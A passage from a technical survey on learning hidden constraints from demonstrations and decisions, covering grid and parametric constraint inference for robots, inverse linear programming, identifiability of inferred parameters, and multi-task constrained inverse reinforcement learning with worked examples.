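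Cutting continuous paths into discrete time points can also yield interior cells, but it weakens the guarantee. If the chosen time points skip the forbidden cell that a path crossed, the method may mark an allowed cell elsewhere on the path as unsafe. The guarantee then holds only for an enlarged version of the region. In an experiment with a simulated car, the method marked some allowed cells as guaranteed unsafe.

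### Assuming a shape

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the grid method is impractical for problems such as learning constraints on the position and tilt of a robot's hand. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with a shape described by a few numbers. If the forbidden region is a box, for example, the learner only has to find its lower and upper limits in each dimension.

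If the forbidden region is a box, it contains the smallest box around any two of its points, so proving that points in its outer shell are forbidden can prove that points deep inside are forbidden too. The box assumption can also prove that unvisited points are allowed. Suppose the forbidden region on a line is a single interval, the expert has visited points 2 and 8, and some point between them is forbidden. An interval that reached below 2 would have to include 2, which the expert visited, so everything below 2 is allowed. Everything above 8 is allowed for the same reason.

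In one test, a robot arm had to keep its hand's three position coordinates and three angles each between a lower and an upper limit. Given seven optimal demonstrations, the method was correct about every state it labeled safe or unsafe. A neural network trained on the same safe and unsafe trajectories was less accurate. The network learned one constraint that approximately fitted the data, while the method took into account every constraint that fitted exactly.

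The guarantees depend on the assumed shape of the forbidden region. For regions made of several boxes, Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantees hold if the learner allows at least as many boxes as the region contains, although allowing too many may leave little that is certain. The guarantees fail if it allows too few. If no solution fits the data, the learner needs more boxes, but finding one that fits never proves that it has enough, because there may be another forbidden box that no demonstration came near.

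The U-shaped forbidden region, for example, takes three boxes to describe, but the learner did not know the number. After two demonstrations, two boxes still fitted the data, and the method marked some allowed places as forbidden. The third demonstration ruled out two boxes. With three boxes, the method no longer made these errors, but it became unsure about some places it had seemed to settle. It eventually found the exact U, but could not prove that parts of it were forbidden, because no shorter path could settle them, even combined with the box assumption.

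The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the shape. In an experiment from the 2018 paper, a robot on hilly ground had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. The researchers divided the range of slopes from 0 to 0.15 into steps of 0.005, instead of dividing up the map. A single demonstration was then enough to recover the limit exactly, but the learner had to be told that slope mattered.

### Imperfect experts and uncertain goals

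People rarely find the shortest path. In a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues had human drivers steer around a box and between trees. They assumed that drivers came within about 10 percent of the best time. If a driver's route had cost c, they treated any route cheaper than 0.9c as certainly unsafe. For a route with cost c′ between 0.9c and c, they set the probability that it was unsafe to:

1 − (c′ − 0.9c) / 0.1c

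A route at 0.95c was therefore unsafe with probability one half. The method gave each cell a probability of being forbidden instead of a yes-or-no value. It still located the obstacle roughly, but with the largest error of any experiment in the paper. The researchers assumed the 10 percent figure, and if drivers are worse than that, some routes treated as certainly unsafe are in fact allowed.

Another kind of imperfect expert finds a *locally optimal* route, one that no small change would improve, but overlooks a much better one elsewhere. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) handles this case with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. The solver looks for constraints under which each demonstration meets these conditions, instead of sampling better paths.

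The method can't prove more by assuming that paths are locally optimal than by assuming they are globally optimal, because every globally optimal path is also locally optimal, and global optimality rules out more candidate constraints. In one example, two paths bend around a box. If they are assumed to be the shortest permitted paths, the method can prove that part of the box is forbidden. If they are assumed to be only locally optimal, a horizontal line with no thickness explains them equally well, because it blocks small improvements to both paths. The method then can't prove that any area around the line is forbidden.

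Uncertainty about the expert's goal can prevent demonstrations from revealing anything about the constraint. The researchers tested two sets of possible cost functions on a pair of demonstrations that would have revealed the whole constraint if the cost were known. The first set had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative, so the expert might have wanted a long path. That preference would explain the detours without an obstacle, so the method could not prove anything safe or unsafe. The second set had 20 unknown weights, all positive, so every cost function in it penalized length, and the method recovered the full constraint. The result depended on whether some permitted goal could explain the detours without a constraint, not on the number of unknown weights.

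In practice, the method based on local optimality often learned more than sampling, because no sampler finds every path better than the demonstrated one. One test used five human demonstrations of a robot bartender carrying a drink, with 15 unknown limits on the arm's position and angle. The sampling method failed to learn that the bar top and the cabinet were forbidden, while the local-optimality method recovered all the safe and unsafe states. Another simulation used a small four-rotor aircraft with 23 unknown limits.

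These later tests needed exact equations for the robot's motion, but the sampling method can work with just a simulator. Zhang and colleagues, whose method learns the motion from the demonstrations, analyze how errors in the learned motion affect the recovered constraint. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots through language, still uses the original inference. It simulates random inputs, keeps the trajectories that score better than the demonstration on the task objective, and looks for a constraint that forbids at least one step of each.

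### Acting before the constraint is settled

Obeying every candidate in the consistent set may leave a robot with no route through a cluttered home. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) instead assign a probability to each remaining candidate. The robot looks for a route that is safe with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, and updates the probabilities when it senses an obstacle along the way.

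The demonstrations change these probabilities only by ruling out candidate constraints, because the method treats a demonstration as equally likely under every constraint that makes it locally optimal. The relative probabilities of the remaining candidates are the same as before the first demonstration. If the designers initially gave a dangerous obstacle a very low probability, and no demonstration went near it, a route through it may still count as safe enough.

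*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm for choosing demonstrations that can reduce this dependence on the initial guess. The algorithm picks a point that its current estimate marks as forbidden and places the next start and goal on opposite sides of it, as close to it as is probably safe. An expert who wants a short path then has to pass along the edge of the forbidden region. In the five-by-five grid, however, no start and goal outside the U would distinguish x from y if the expert minimizes path length.

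## Recovering the limits of a linear program from good and bad decisions

The quantities that factory managers, power-grid operators and doctors choose can reveal hidden constraints, just as choices of route can. Inverse optimization, which works backward from a decision to the problem it solves, seems to have begun with geophysicists in the 1970s, according to *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025). Most work since then has taken the constraints as known and recovered the objective. Recovering constraints is harder, partly because many constraints can explain the same decision.

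### What one optimal decision reveals

The effect is easy to see in a *linear program*, where the objective and the limits are all weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. Suppose a plant makes x tonnes of solvent A and y tonnes of solvent B each day. Its safety rules limit x to 4 and y to 3. Both production lines share a ventilation system, so the rules also limit the total to 6. Solvent A earns a profit of 2 per tonne and solvent B earns 1. The manager's problem is:

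maximize 2x + y subject to x ≤ 4, y ≤ 3, x + y ≤ 6

The best permitted plan is (4, 2), with a profit of 10. An inspector knows the profits and sees the plan, but doesn't know the rules. If the manager always picks the best permitted plan, the inspector can conclude that (4, 2) is acceptable and that every plan with a profit above 10 is unacceptable.

At (4, 2), the limits x ≤ 4 and x + y ≤ 6 are active. Adding them gives 2x + y ≤ 10, which proves that no permitted plan earns more than 10. The proof doesn't use the limit on y, so the manager would still choose (4, 2) if that limit were any number from 2 up.

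The inspector can't be sure of the active limits either. The single limit 2x + y ≤ 10 explains the decision equally well, because (4, 2) then ties with other plans for the highest profit. The separate limits x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 2, which leave out the ventilation system, also explain it equally well.

Someone who knew the rules but not the profits would face a similar problem. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) explains that the objectives making a decision optimal in a linear program form a cone generated by the active constraints. At (4, 2), that cone contains every objective in which a tonne of A earns at least as much as a tonne of B.

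### A second objective and a rejected plan

Now suppose prices change, so that A earns 1 per tonne and B earns 2. The manager switches to (3, 3), with a profit of 9. The single limit 2x + y ≤ 10 no longer fits the manager's choices, because under it the manager could have made 10 tonnes of B and earned 20.

Separate limits on x and y don't fit either. To permit both (4, 2) and (3, 3), they would have to let x reach 4 and y reach 3, which would also permit (4, 3). But (4, 3) would have earned 11 at the old prices, more than the 10 the manager settled for, so there must be a joint limit on x and y.

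If a safety officer rejects (4, 3), the inspector can reach the same conclusion without knowing the profits or trusting the manager to find the best plan. The rejection adds no information if the inspector already knows that the manager's plans are optimal.

The three labels don't determine the slope of the joint limit, because any downward slope fits them. If the limit is px + qy ≤ r, with p and q positive, then 4p + 3q is larger than both 4p + 2q and 3p + 3q, so some r permits the two accepted plans and forbids (4, 3).

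If the inspector knows that the only limits are one joint limit and upper limits on x and y, optimality fixes the joint limit's slope. If the joint limit weren't active at (4, 2), the manager could have stopped there only because of a limit y ≤ 2, but (3, 3) would violate that limit. The joint limit must also be active at (3, 3) by the same reasoning, and the only line through both points is x + y = 6. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) proves a general version for control tasks. With n variables, n linearly independent points known to lie on a linear limit determine it, up to scale if its right-hand side is also unknown.

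If there may be two joint limits, the pair 2x + y ≤ 10 and x + 2y ≤ 9 is also consistent with both decisions. This pair permits (3.6, 2.6), which the true rules forbid because the total is 6.2. Labeling that near-boundary plan would rule out the pair. So would observing the manager's decision on a day when both solvents earn 1 per tonne, because the manager would earn 6 under the true rules and 6⅓ under the pair.

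Days on which only one solvent sells would reveal the remaining limits, since the manager would stop at 4 tonnes of A or 3 tonnes of B. The inspector would then know that everything beyond the true limits is forbidden. If making less is always allowed, the plans (4, 2) and (3, 3) already prove that everything within the limits is permitted, because linear limits that permit two plans also permit any mixture of them.

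Changing a known limit can be as informative as changing prices. *Learning from Rational Behavior* (2015) studies how to predict decisions when the objective stays fixed but a known extra limit changes each day. Suppose a shortage restricts the plant to 2 tonnes of A. At the original prices, the manager now chooses (2, 3), which makes the limit on B active.

Reasons for a rejection also help. An officer who says that (4, 3) overloads the ventilation tells the inspector more than one who just says no. In *Solving Linear Programming with Constraints Unknown* (2013), the learner proposes points and, for each rejected one, finds out which constraint it violated, or only one of them if it violated several.

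### When a perfect fit proves little

The inspector knew the profits, but Chan and Kaw (2018), in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, consider the harder case of inferring both the constraints and the objective from a single decision. The constraints have the form aᵢ · x ≥ bᵢ, where x is now the whole decision. The numbers bᵢ are given, and the method chooses the coefficient vectors aᵢ and a cost vector c, where the objective is to minimize c · x.

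Chan and Kaw point out that a method that can freely choose the constraint coefficients can always make the observed decision optimal. It only has to move one boundary to pass through the decision, then set the cost vector perpendicular to that boundary. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the constraints are right.

Some perfect fits are also trivial. If c = 0, every permitted decision costs the same, so all of them are optimal. If aᵢ = 0, the constraint reads 0 ≥ bᵢ, which doesn't depend on the decision at all. Chan and Kaw exclude these solutions with two conditions:

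- The multipliers of the constraints must add up to 1. Without this condition, the method could set all the multipliers and the cost vector to zero.
- For each constraint, either bᵢ is positive or the user's side conditions rule out aᵢ = 0. If bᵢ is positive, 0 ≥ bᵢ is false, so a zero vector would forbid the observed decision.

The side conditions contain whatever the user knows about the coefficients, such as their signs or ranges, and they can make a perfect fit impossible. In one of the paper's examples, the observed decision is (−2, 6), and the side conditions keep it at least 3, 18 and 2 units inside the limits of the three constraints. The method chooses the third constraint, which has the smallest gap, but the decision still isn't optimal. This misfit means that either a side condition is wrong or the person did not choose the best permitted option.

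Without side conditions, the method needs a prior guess at the constraints and changes it as little as possible. In another example with the same decision, the guess is x ≥ −6, y ≥ −6 and 2x + y ≤ 10. The decision lies strictly inside all three limits. Making one of them active would mean moving its coefficients a distance of 0.63, 1.90 or 1.26, respectively, so the method makes the smallest change and replaces x ≥ −6 with 1.2x − 0.6y ≥ −6. If the user had tripled the penalty for changing that constraint, the method would have changed 2x + y ≤ 10 instead. Since the decision is the same in both cases, the choice between the two answers depends entirely on the user's settings.

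More data and a known objective don't always solve the problem. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, tried to recover the layout of a simulated power network from the output of its power plants. The network had five regions, three plants and five transmission lines. The learner knew the costs, the demand in each region, the plants' locations and each line's capacity, but not which regions the lines connected or how much power flowed through them.

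The method recovered a network with only four lines from 100 optimal decisions. The loss was zero, which Ren and colleagues prove is possible only if every observed decision is optimal under the recovered constraints. At least two different networks therefore fit the data perfectly. Either can be used to predict the plants' output under the conditions in the data, but an engineer would need the real one to work out what happens when a line fails.

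### Learning from accepted and rejected treatment plans

Rejected decisions can rule out constraints that are too lax, even if nobody knows whether the accepted decisions were optimal. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022), in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, use both kinds to infer the unwritten rules by which cancer doctors approve radiation plans. Their method assumes a known objective and a *convex* set of acceptable plans, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. It then works as follows:

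1. Among the accepted plans and their mixtures, find the one with the best objective value.
2. Add a constraint that makes this plan optimal.
3. Find further constraints such that every accepted plan satisfies all of them and every rejected plan violates at least one constraint.

In the solvent example, with profits of 2 and 1 and the accepted plans (4, 2) and (3, 3), step 2 adds the constraint 2x + y ≤ 10. This constraint is correct if the manager looked for the most profitable permitted plan. But if nobody ever proposed a more profitable plan, the constraint would forbid such plans only because they were missing from the data.

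Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi show that the method needs at most one constraint per rejected plan, plus one for optimality. But if a rejected plan is a weighted average of accepted ones, no convex set can include all the accepted plans and exclude the rejected one. This would happen if (3.5, 2.5), halfway between the accepted solvent plans, were rejected.

Many sets of constraints usually satisfy step 3. In the cancer application, the method chose boundaries as far from the rejected plans and as close to the accepted ones as possible. This makes the learned constraint conservative, which is sensible if approving a bad plan is worse than sending a good one back for review.

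The application was radiation therapy for breast cancer, where the radiation has to reach the target tissue but spare the heart and lungs. The researchers had plans for five real patients, and doctors had accepted four of the plans and rejected one. The researchers made 20 variants of each plan by randomly changing the doses by up to 20 percent, and gave each variant the same label as its original. They described each of the 105 plans with 14 features and inferred 10 linear constraints from a random 60 percent of the plans.

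None of the accepted plans met all eight of the written clinical guidelines, so the doctors were clearly not using the guidelines as their rule. The inferred constraints matched the labels much better. Of the test plans that satisfied them, 98.4 percent were labeled "accepted", and 94.2 percent of the accepted test plans satisfied them. Over 50 random splits, five standard measures each averaged between 95 and 100 percent. The lowest average was for recognizing rejected plans, which the researchers attribute to the small number of rejections.

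These figures are weak evidence that the method found the doctors' rule. Nearly every test plan had close variants in the training data, and all the rejected plans came from a single patient, so the method could score well by learning to recognize that patient's plan. The 10 constraints also contain 150 unknown numbers, far more than one real rejection can determine. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi credit the built-in structure of the optimization problem for the good results when the method trained on only 20 percent of the plans, but the similarity of the variants could also explain them. They leave noisy data and overfitting to future work.

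### When a known limit hides the answer

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, state a condition under which decisions can identify an unknown parameter θ. The parameter may belong to the objective or to the constraints. Each decision also depends on an external input u, such as the day's prices, which the observer can see. Let S(u, θ) be the set of optimal decisions, and let θ₀ be the true parameter. The central requirement is that for every other value θ:

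P( S(u, θ) and S(u, θ₀) are a positive distance apart ) > 0

In other words, every wrong value must predict a different decision for some inputs that actually occur.

The condition also requires that the observed decision equal an optimal one plus random noise that averages zero and doesn't depend on the input, and that ties between optimal decisions have probability zero. Ties have probability zero in a linear program if the prices vary continuously. Such variation would help the inspector too. The pair 2x + y ≤ 10 and x + 2y ≤ 9 explained the manager's plans only because those plans tied with other optimal plans. If A had earned 2.1 per tonne instead of 2, a manager limited by the pair would have switched to 5 tonnes of A and none of B, while the real manager would have stayed at (4, 2).

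Aswani and colleagues give an example in which a known limit hides the parameter. Someone wants to turn a dial to a preferred setting θ between 0 and 2, but the dial stops at 1. The person solves:

minimize (x − θ)² subject to x ≤ 1

If we see the dial at 1, θ could be anything from 1 to 2, and repeated observations won't narrow it down. If an external input u, such as the weather, shifts the preferred setting to θ + u, the dial shows θ + u or 1, whichever is smaller. When u = −1, the preferred setting is never above 1, so the dial shows θ − 1 and we can recover θ exactly. θ is therefore identifiable if inputs of −1 or less have a positive probability. Smaller shifts may not be enough. For example, if θ is 1.8 and u never falls below −0.5, the dial always shows 1.

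Learning a hidden limit has the opposite requirement. If we know what setting the person wants but not where the dial stops, we learn the limit only on days when they want to go past it. Data that are good for learning a person's goal can therefore be useless for learning their constraints.

### Identifiable but wrongly estimated

Even if the data identify a parameter, a poor estimation method can converge to the wrong value. Statisticians call a method *consistent* if its estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows.

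Aswani and colleagues prove that a method can be inconsistent even when the parameter is identifiable. In their example, the decision has to lie between 0 and 10:

minimize x² − (θ + u)x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 10

The best decision is the smaller of (θ + u)/2 and 10. The true θ is 10, and the input u is 0 or 20 with equal probability. When u is 0, the best decision is 5, and noise makes the observer see 4 or 6. These observations average 5, so they identify θ. When u is 20, the best decision is 10 for any θ from 0 to 10, so the observed values of 9 or 11 contain no information about θ.

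Two methods from earlier papers nevertheless give the wrong θ on this problem. With unlimited data, one converges to about 9.84 and the other to about 6.59. Both choose the θ that makes the noisy observations as close to optimal as possible. When u is 20, they treat an observed 9 as a decision to stop short of the limit, so they lower θ to bring it closer to optimal. Without the observations at u = 20, both methods return exactly 10.

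Aswani and colleagues instead choose the θ whose predicted decisions are closest to the observed ones. At u = 20, every θ predicts the same decision, so those observations no longer affect the estimate. They prove that this approach is consistent under suitable conditions and that the general problem is NP-hard. In a test on thermostat settings from a university building, their method had a mean squared prediction error of about 1.3, compared with 2.2 for both earlier methods.

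A single estimate also doesn't show whether the parameter is identifiable. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) instead constructs credible regions, which are sets of parameter values that contain the true one with a chosen probability, given the data and the prior assumptions. For a dial that always shows 1, the region would stay wide no matter how many observations were collected.

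## A robot that performs several tasks under one shared constraint

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) opens with the example of a household robot that must not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. The owner would hardly think to state this rule, which stays the same from one chore to the next while the reward changes. The solvent plant's limits also stayed the same when prices changed, and the manager's new plan revealed more of them. But the manager chose two quantities, while the robot chooses how to act over many steps with uncertain outcomes.

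### The decision problem

The usual model is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which has these parts:

- states s, such as the positions of the robot and the plates, and actions a
- the probability that action a in state s leads to each next state, and the probability of starting in each state
- a reward r(s, a) for each step, which depends on the task
- a cost c(s, a) for each step and a threshold b for the total cost (there may be several costs, each with its own threshold)
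- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count less

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot should use the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most the threshold b. If costs are never negative and b is zero, the constraint is *hard*, and the robot may never do anything that has a cost. If b is positive, the constraint is *soft*.

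The *occupancy measure* μ(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. It turns the problem into:

maximize Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) subject to Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b

The robot can be in a state only as often as it starts there or its earlier actions lead there, which adds one linear equation per state. The whole problem is therefore a linear program like the manager's, with μ as the plan.

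Suppose the robot can put away plates in three ways. Carrying them one at a time never breaks any, hurrying breaks 4 in 1,000, and stacking breaks 2 in 1,000. The owner tolerates at most 1 broken plate in 1,000. If the robot hurries with a share x of the plates and stacks a share y, the constraint is 4x + 2y ≤ 1.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues assume that the learner knows each task's reward, but not the cost function. It has demonstrations from an expert and a set of candidate cost functions. Their method is a game between two algorithms, a *policy player* and a *constraint player*:

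1. The constraint player proposes a cost function.
2. The policy player finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost is no higher than the expert's.
3. The constraint player picks a new cost function, one that makes the policies found so far as costly as possible compared with the expert's.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3.

If the first cost function forbids nothing, the policy player hurries with every plate. The expert hurried with only a few, so the constraint player penalizes hurrying.

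The researchers prove that if the true cost function is among the candidates, then after enough rounds at least one proposed cost function leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and whose true cost is at most slightly higher than the expert's. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. The guarantee covers only the demonstrated task, and the learned cost function may differ from the true one.

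### Why one task makes the learner forbid too much

Training algorithms usually reward some randomness so that the policy keeps exploring. The policy player therefore occasionally visits every reachable state, while the expert visits only a few. Each state the expert skipped helps distinguish the two, so the constraint player does best by forbidding all of them. For example, a robot trained only on demonstrations of making toast could learn a constraint that forbids using the sink.

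Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in a method without a game. They assume that the expert takes a path τ with total reward R(τ) with probability

P(τ) = e^R(τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^R(τ) over all permitted paths. Forbidding a path that the expert never took lowers Z, which makes the demonstrated paths more likely. If an expert takes the same one of three equally good routes ten times, forbidding the other two makes the demonstrations 3^10 = 59,049 times as likely. Even after a single demonstration, forbidding them triples the likelihood. If every set of forbidden state-action pairs is a candidate, the best fit therefore always forbids everything the expert didn't do.

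Scobee and Sastry look for a small set of constraints instead. They begin with none and add one forbidden state, action or feature at a time, each time choosing the one that rules out the largest share of the paths they would otherwise expect without ruling out any demonstration. They stop when another constraint would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe the underlying objective as a trade-off between the likelihood of the demonstrations and the size of the constraint set, with a user-chosen weight.

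In a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, every constraint this method found was correct, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right of the start, so an expert would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method marked enough of the obstacle's cells to make crossing it unlikely, but it missed others and marked three cells outside the obstacle. A lower stopping threshold could have found more of the obstacle at the risk of adding more false constraints, and the demonstrations alone don't determine the right threshold.

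Some methods give each step a probability of being safe and multiply the probabilities along a path. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that one unfamiliar step can then make the whole path look unsafe. The product also shrinks as the path gets longer, so a path of 100 steps that are each 99 percent likely to be safe scores only 37 percent. Their method learns a policy directly, without trying to recover the constraint, and tries to keep the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states below that of demonstrated actions.

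### How many experts identify the constraint

Kim and colleagues address the problem by using demonstrations of several tasks. Each task has its own policy player, but all tasks share one constraint player, which may only propose cost functions that every expert obeyed. For example, if an expert uses the sink in one demonstration, the shared constraint can't forbid using it.

With enough tasks, the experts' behavior can identify the constraint. Suppose one task rewards hurrying and another rewards stacking. In the first, the best permitted policy hurries with a quarter of the plates and carries the rest one at a time, so (x, y) is (1/4, 0). In the second, it stacks half the plates, so (x, y) is (0, 1/2). In two dimensions, the boundary of the permitted policies is a straight line, and the only line through both points is 4x + 2y = 1. This determines the costs only up to scale, because doubling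 them and the threshold leaves the same policies permitted.

With only the first expert, the line could still pivot around (1/4, 0). Adding a third task that rewarded careful handling wouldn't help, because the constraint wouldn't be active in that task.

The paper's general lemma asks for as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. Each must run up against the constraint, so that some forbidden policy would earn more. No expert's occupancy measure may be a mixture of the others'. The true cost function is then, up to scale, the only nonzero c that satisfies

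Σ (μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)) c(s, a) = 0 for every pair of experts i and j

These conditions need some correction. The plate example has three state-action pairs, but three different points on a line can't meet the third condition, because the middle one is always a mixture of the outer two. Two experts are enough in this example because the three shares must add up to 1. In general, each state's equation reduces the number of experts needed by one.

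In larger problems, the third condition is too weak. For example, none of the four corners of a square is a mixture of the others, but together they determine only a plane. The experts have to be linearly independent. The paper's discussion includes this requirement, but the lemma omits it. Even when the experts are linearly independent, two cost functions can differ on individual steps and still permit the same policies. These differences can matter if the robot moves to a new environment.

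Both counts are high. A grid with 100 cells and four moves has 400 state-action pairs, so the lemma requires 400 experts, and the corrected count is 300.

### Safety on familiar tasks without identification

Kim and colleagues conclude that identification is "too strong a goal". The learner only needs to be right about the places where its rewards will take it. They assume that tasks come independently from one probability distribution, and show that the learner can estimate how well every candidate separates the learned policies from the experts' if the number of tasks K satisfies

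K ≥ O( log(|F| / δ) · (2T)² / ε² )

Here |F| is the number of candidates, T is the number of steps in a task, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Squaring the number of candidates at most doubles the number of tasks needed, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. With enough tasks and rounds of the game, the learned constraint leads to policies that are on average nearly as safe as the experts' and earn nearly as much reward, including on new tasks from the same distribution.

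Since this is an average, the robot could break plates every time it performs some rare chore without affecting the result much.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to tasks in other settings, just as the chat labels didn't determine how a monitor should treat the warehouse's emails. Demonstrations of chores in a kitchen without vases are consistent with both "don't break plates" and "don't break plates or vases". A robot that learned the first rule may knock over a vase to save time when it dusts the living room. A single demonstration in which the expert took a slower route around a vase could rule out the first rule.

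### Ants and mazes

Kim and colleagues tested the game on a simulated four-legged robot known as the ant. In the first two experiments, the ant performed a single task. It had to stay below a speed of 0.75 in one experiment and on one side of a sloping line in the other. The learner received 20 expert runs and considered only linear functions of the speed or the position, which narrowed the candidates so much that one task was enough. After ten rounds, the learned speed limit was off by 0.006, and the slope of the learned line was correct to three decimal places.

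Kim and colleagues also tried a version of the method that Chou and colleagues had used on grids, and its errors were 0.246 for the speed and 0.311 for the slope. The paths had more than 1,000 steps and randomly sampling better ones was impractical, so they searched for better policies with reinforcement learning instead, which means this isn't a test of the original method.

With noise added to the expert's actions, the game no longer recovered the exact constraints, but the learned policy still earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

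The multi-task experiment used a maze with ten goals, one in each cell of the rightmost column. The ant could walk through walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. The researchers trained neural networks to find the walls and then summarized the results on a ten-by-ten grid.

| Training data | Open cells marked as wall | Goals marked as wall |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 of 64 | 7 of 10 |
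| All ten tasks together | 0 of 64 | 0 of 10 |

Training a separate network for each task and combining the results afterward also worked badly. Averaging the ten networks marked six goals as wall, and taking the highest value for each cell marked all ten. When the tasks share one network, a visit by any expert is evidence that the cell is open for everyone. Separate networks lose this information, because each one rates the other experts' routes as likely to be wall.

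The shared network marked every wall cell correctly, but the demonstrations didn't necessarily prove that all of those cells were forbidden. The grid-world theorem showed that demonstrations can prove this only for the outer shell of a thick wall. A learner that forbids every unvisited cell would also get this maze right if the experts' routes covered all the corridors.

### Permitting only mixtures of demonstrated behavior

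*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how this caution can guarantee that every permitted policy is safe. The method requires safe demonstrations, but they need not be optimal and their rewards can be unknown. It describes each policy by its expected total of certain features, such as speed or crashes, and assumes that costs are weighted sums of these features. If two policies stay within the cost threshold, so does any policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of theirs. The method therefore permits every policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of those demonstrated, and forbids all others.

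Given the plate experts at (1/4, 0) and (0, 1/2), this method would permit only the policies on the line between them. The robot couldn't carry every plate separately, which is the safest option, because nobody had demonstrated it. This restriction is unavoidable without further assumptions. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy outside the mixtures of demonstrated policies violates some constraint that fits all the demonstrations. For example, the demonstrations are consistent with a rule against working too slowly. One demonstration of careful handling, at (0, 0), would extend the permitted policies to the full triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/4, 0) and (0, 1/2).

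The permitted set generally grows toward the true safe set as demonstrations reach more of the true set's corners. If the experts are optimal, all rewards are linear in the features, and new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, the expected loss of reward goes to zero as demonstrations are added. This can take many demonstrations. For a safe set with 100 corners, the paper's bound is about 15,000 demonstrations for a 95 percent chance of losing no reward on a new task.

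Kim and colleagues object that the method makes the learner replay earlier behavior, so it may do very poorly on a new task. The objection is strongest when the features record every state and action separately. The learner can combine broader features in new ways. In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars that turned left or right at an intersection, then used them for a car that had to go straight. The policies were safe and, with about 200 demonstrations, earned high rewards. When the optimizer couldn't find a permitted policy, the car didn't move.

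The paper also shows why adding the same penalty to every task's reward can't always replace a shared constraint. Suppose the robot puts plates on two shelves, and each shelf may hold at most half of them, so the robot must split the plates evenly. In one task, both shelves earn a reward of 1. In another, the left shelf earns 0 and the right shelf earns 1. For an even split to be optimal, the reward minus the penalty must be the same for both shelves. This requires equal penalties in the first task, but a penalty 1 higher for the right shelf in the second.

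Kim and colleagues reply that their method can scale the penalty differently for each task. A penalty of 1 on the right shelf works if its weight is 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. But a third task that favored the left shelf would need a higher penalty on the left, which no positive weight can produce. Each shelf would then need its own penalty, just as each has its own limit in the original problem.

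Even penalties that make the shelves equally attractive don't keep the robot safe, because they leave it indifferent between splitting the plates evenly and putting them all on one shelf, which the limits forbid. In Lindner and colleagues' grid experiments, none of the methods that learned a reward or penalty, including one that knew the experts' true rewards, produced safe policies.

### When a limit looks like a preference

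Lindner and colleagues' method doesn't need the reward because it doesn't try to explain why the experts acted as they did. A learner that does try to explain this, but is given neither the reward nor the constraint, can mistake one for the other. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) analyzes how this happens, though its learner is given the constraint and infers the reward.

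They assume that the expert's objective includes a term, such as a bonus for randomness, that makes the best policy unique. Under mild conditions, the best policy for reward r under the constraint is then also the best policy for the reward

r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)

without any constraint. The multiplier λ ≥ 0 can be positive only if the constraint is active. An observer who doesn't know about the constraint can therefore explain the expert's behavior equally well with a reward that already includes the penalty.

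The paper's example has one state and two actions. Say the robot can carry plates separately or stack them, and may stack at most 75 percent of the time. Stacking earns 2 more reward than carrying them separately, and the robot also gets a bonus for randomness, so without the limit it would stack 88 percent of the time. With the limit, it stacks exactly 75 percent of the time. An observer who ignores the limit will infer that stacking earns only about 1.1 more (the natural logarithm of 3), because the limit imposes a penalty of about 0.9 on stacking.

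As with the dial that stopped at 1, an observer who knows the limit can conclude only that the advantage is at least 1.1. If the owner lifted the limit, an advantage of 1.1 would predict 75 percent stacking, and an advantage of 5 would predict 99 percent.

An expert who stacks 75 percent of the time could have a modest preference for stacking and no limit on it, or a strong preference and a limit, so this rate alone doesn't show whether there is a constraint. If the owner made stacking more valuable and the expert still stacked 75 percent of the time, that would be evidence of a limit.

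Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a strict condition for transfer. Suppose a learned reward has to predict the expert's behavior for every small change in the dynamics, which are the probabilities that an action leads to each next state, and for every threshold. Under the paper's assumptions, this is possible if and only if the learner has recovered the true reward up to a constant. If there is more than one state and any function of state and action could be the reward, demonstrations from one environment never achieve this. One can always add to the reward

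η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

where η is any function of the state and s′ is the next state. This change, known as *potential shaping*, has no effect on the best policy under the original dynamics, but it can change the best policy under new ones.

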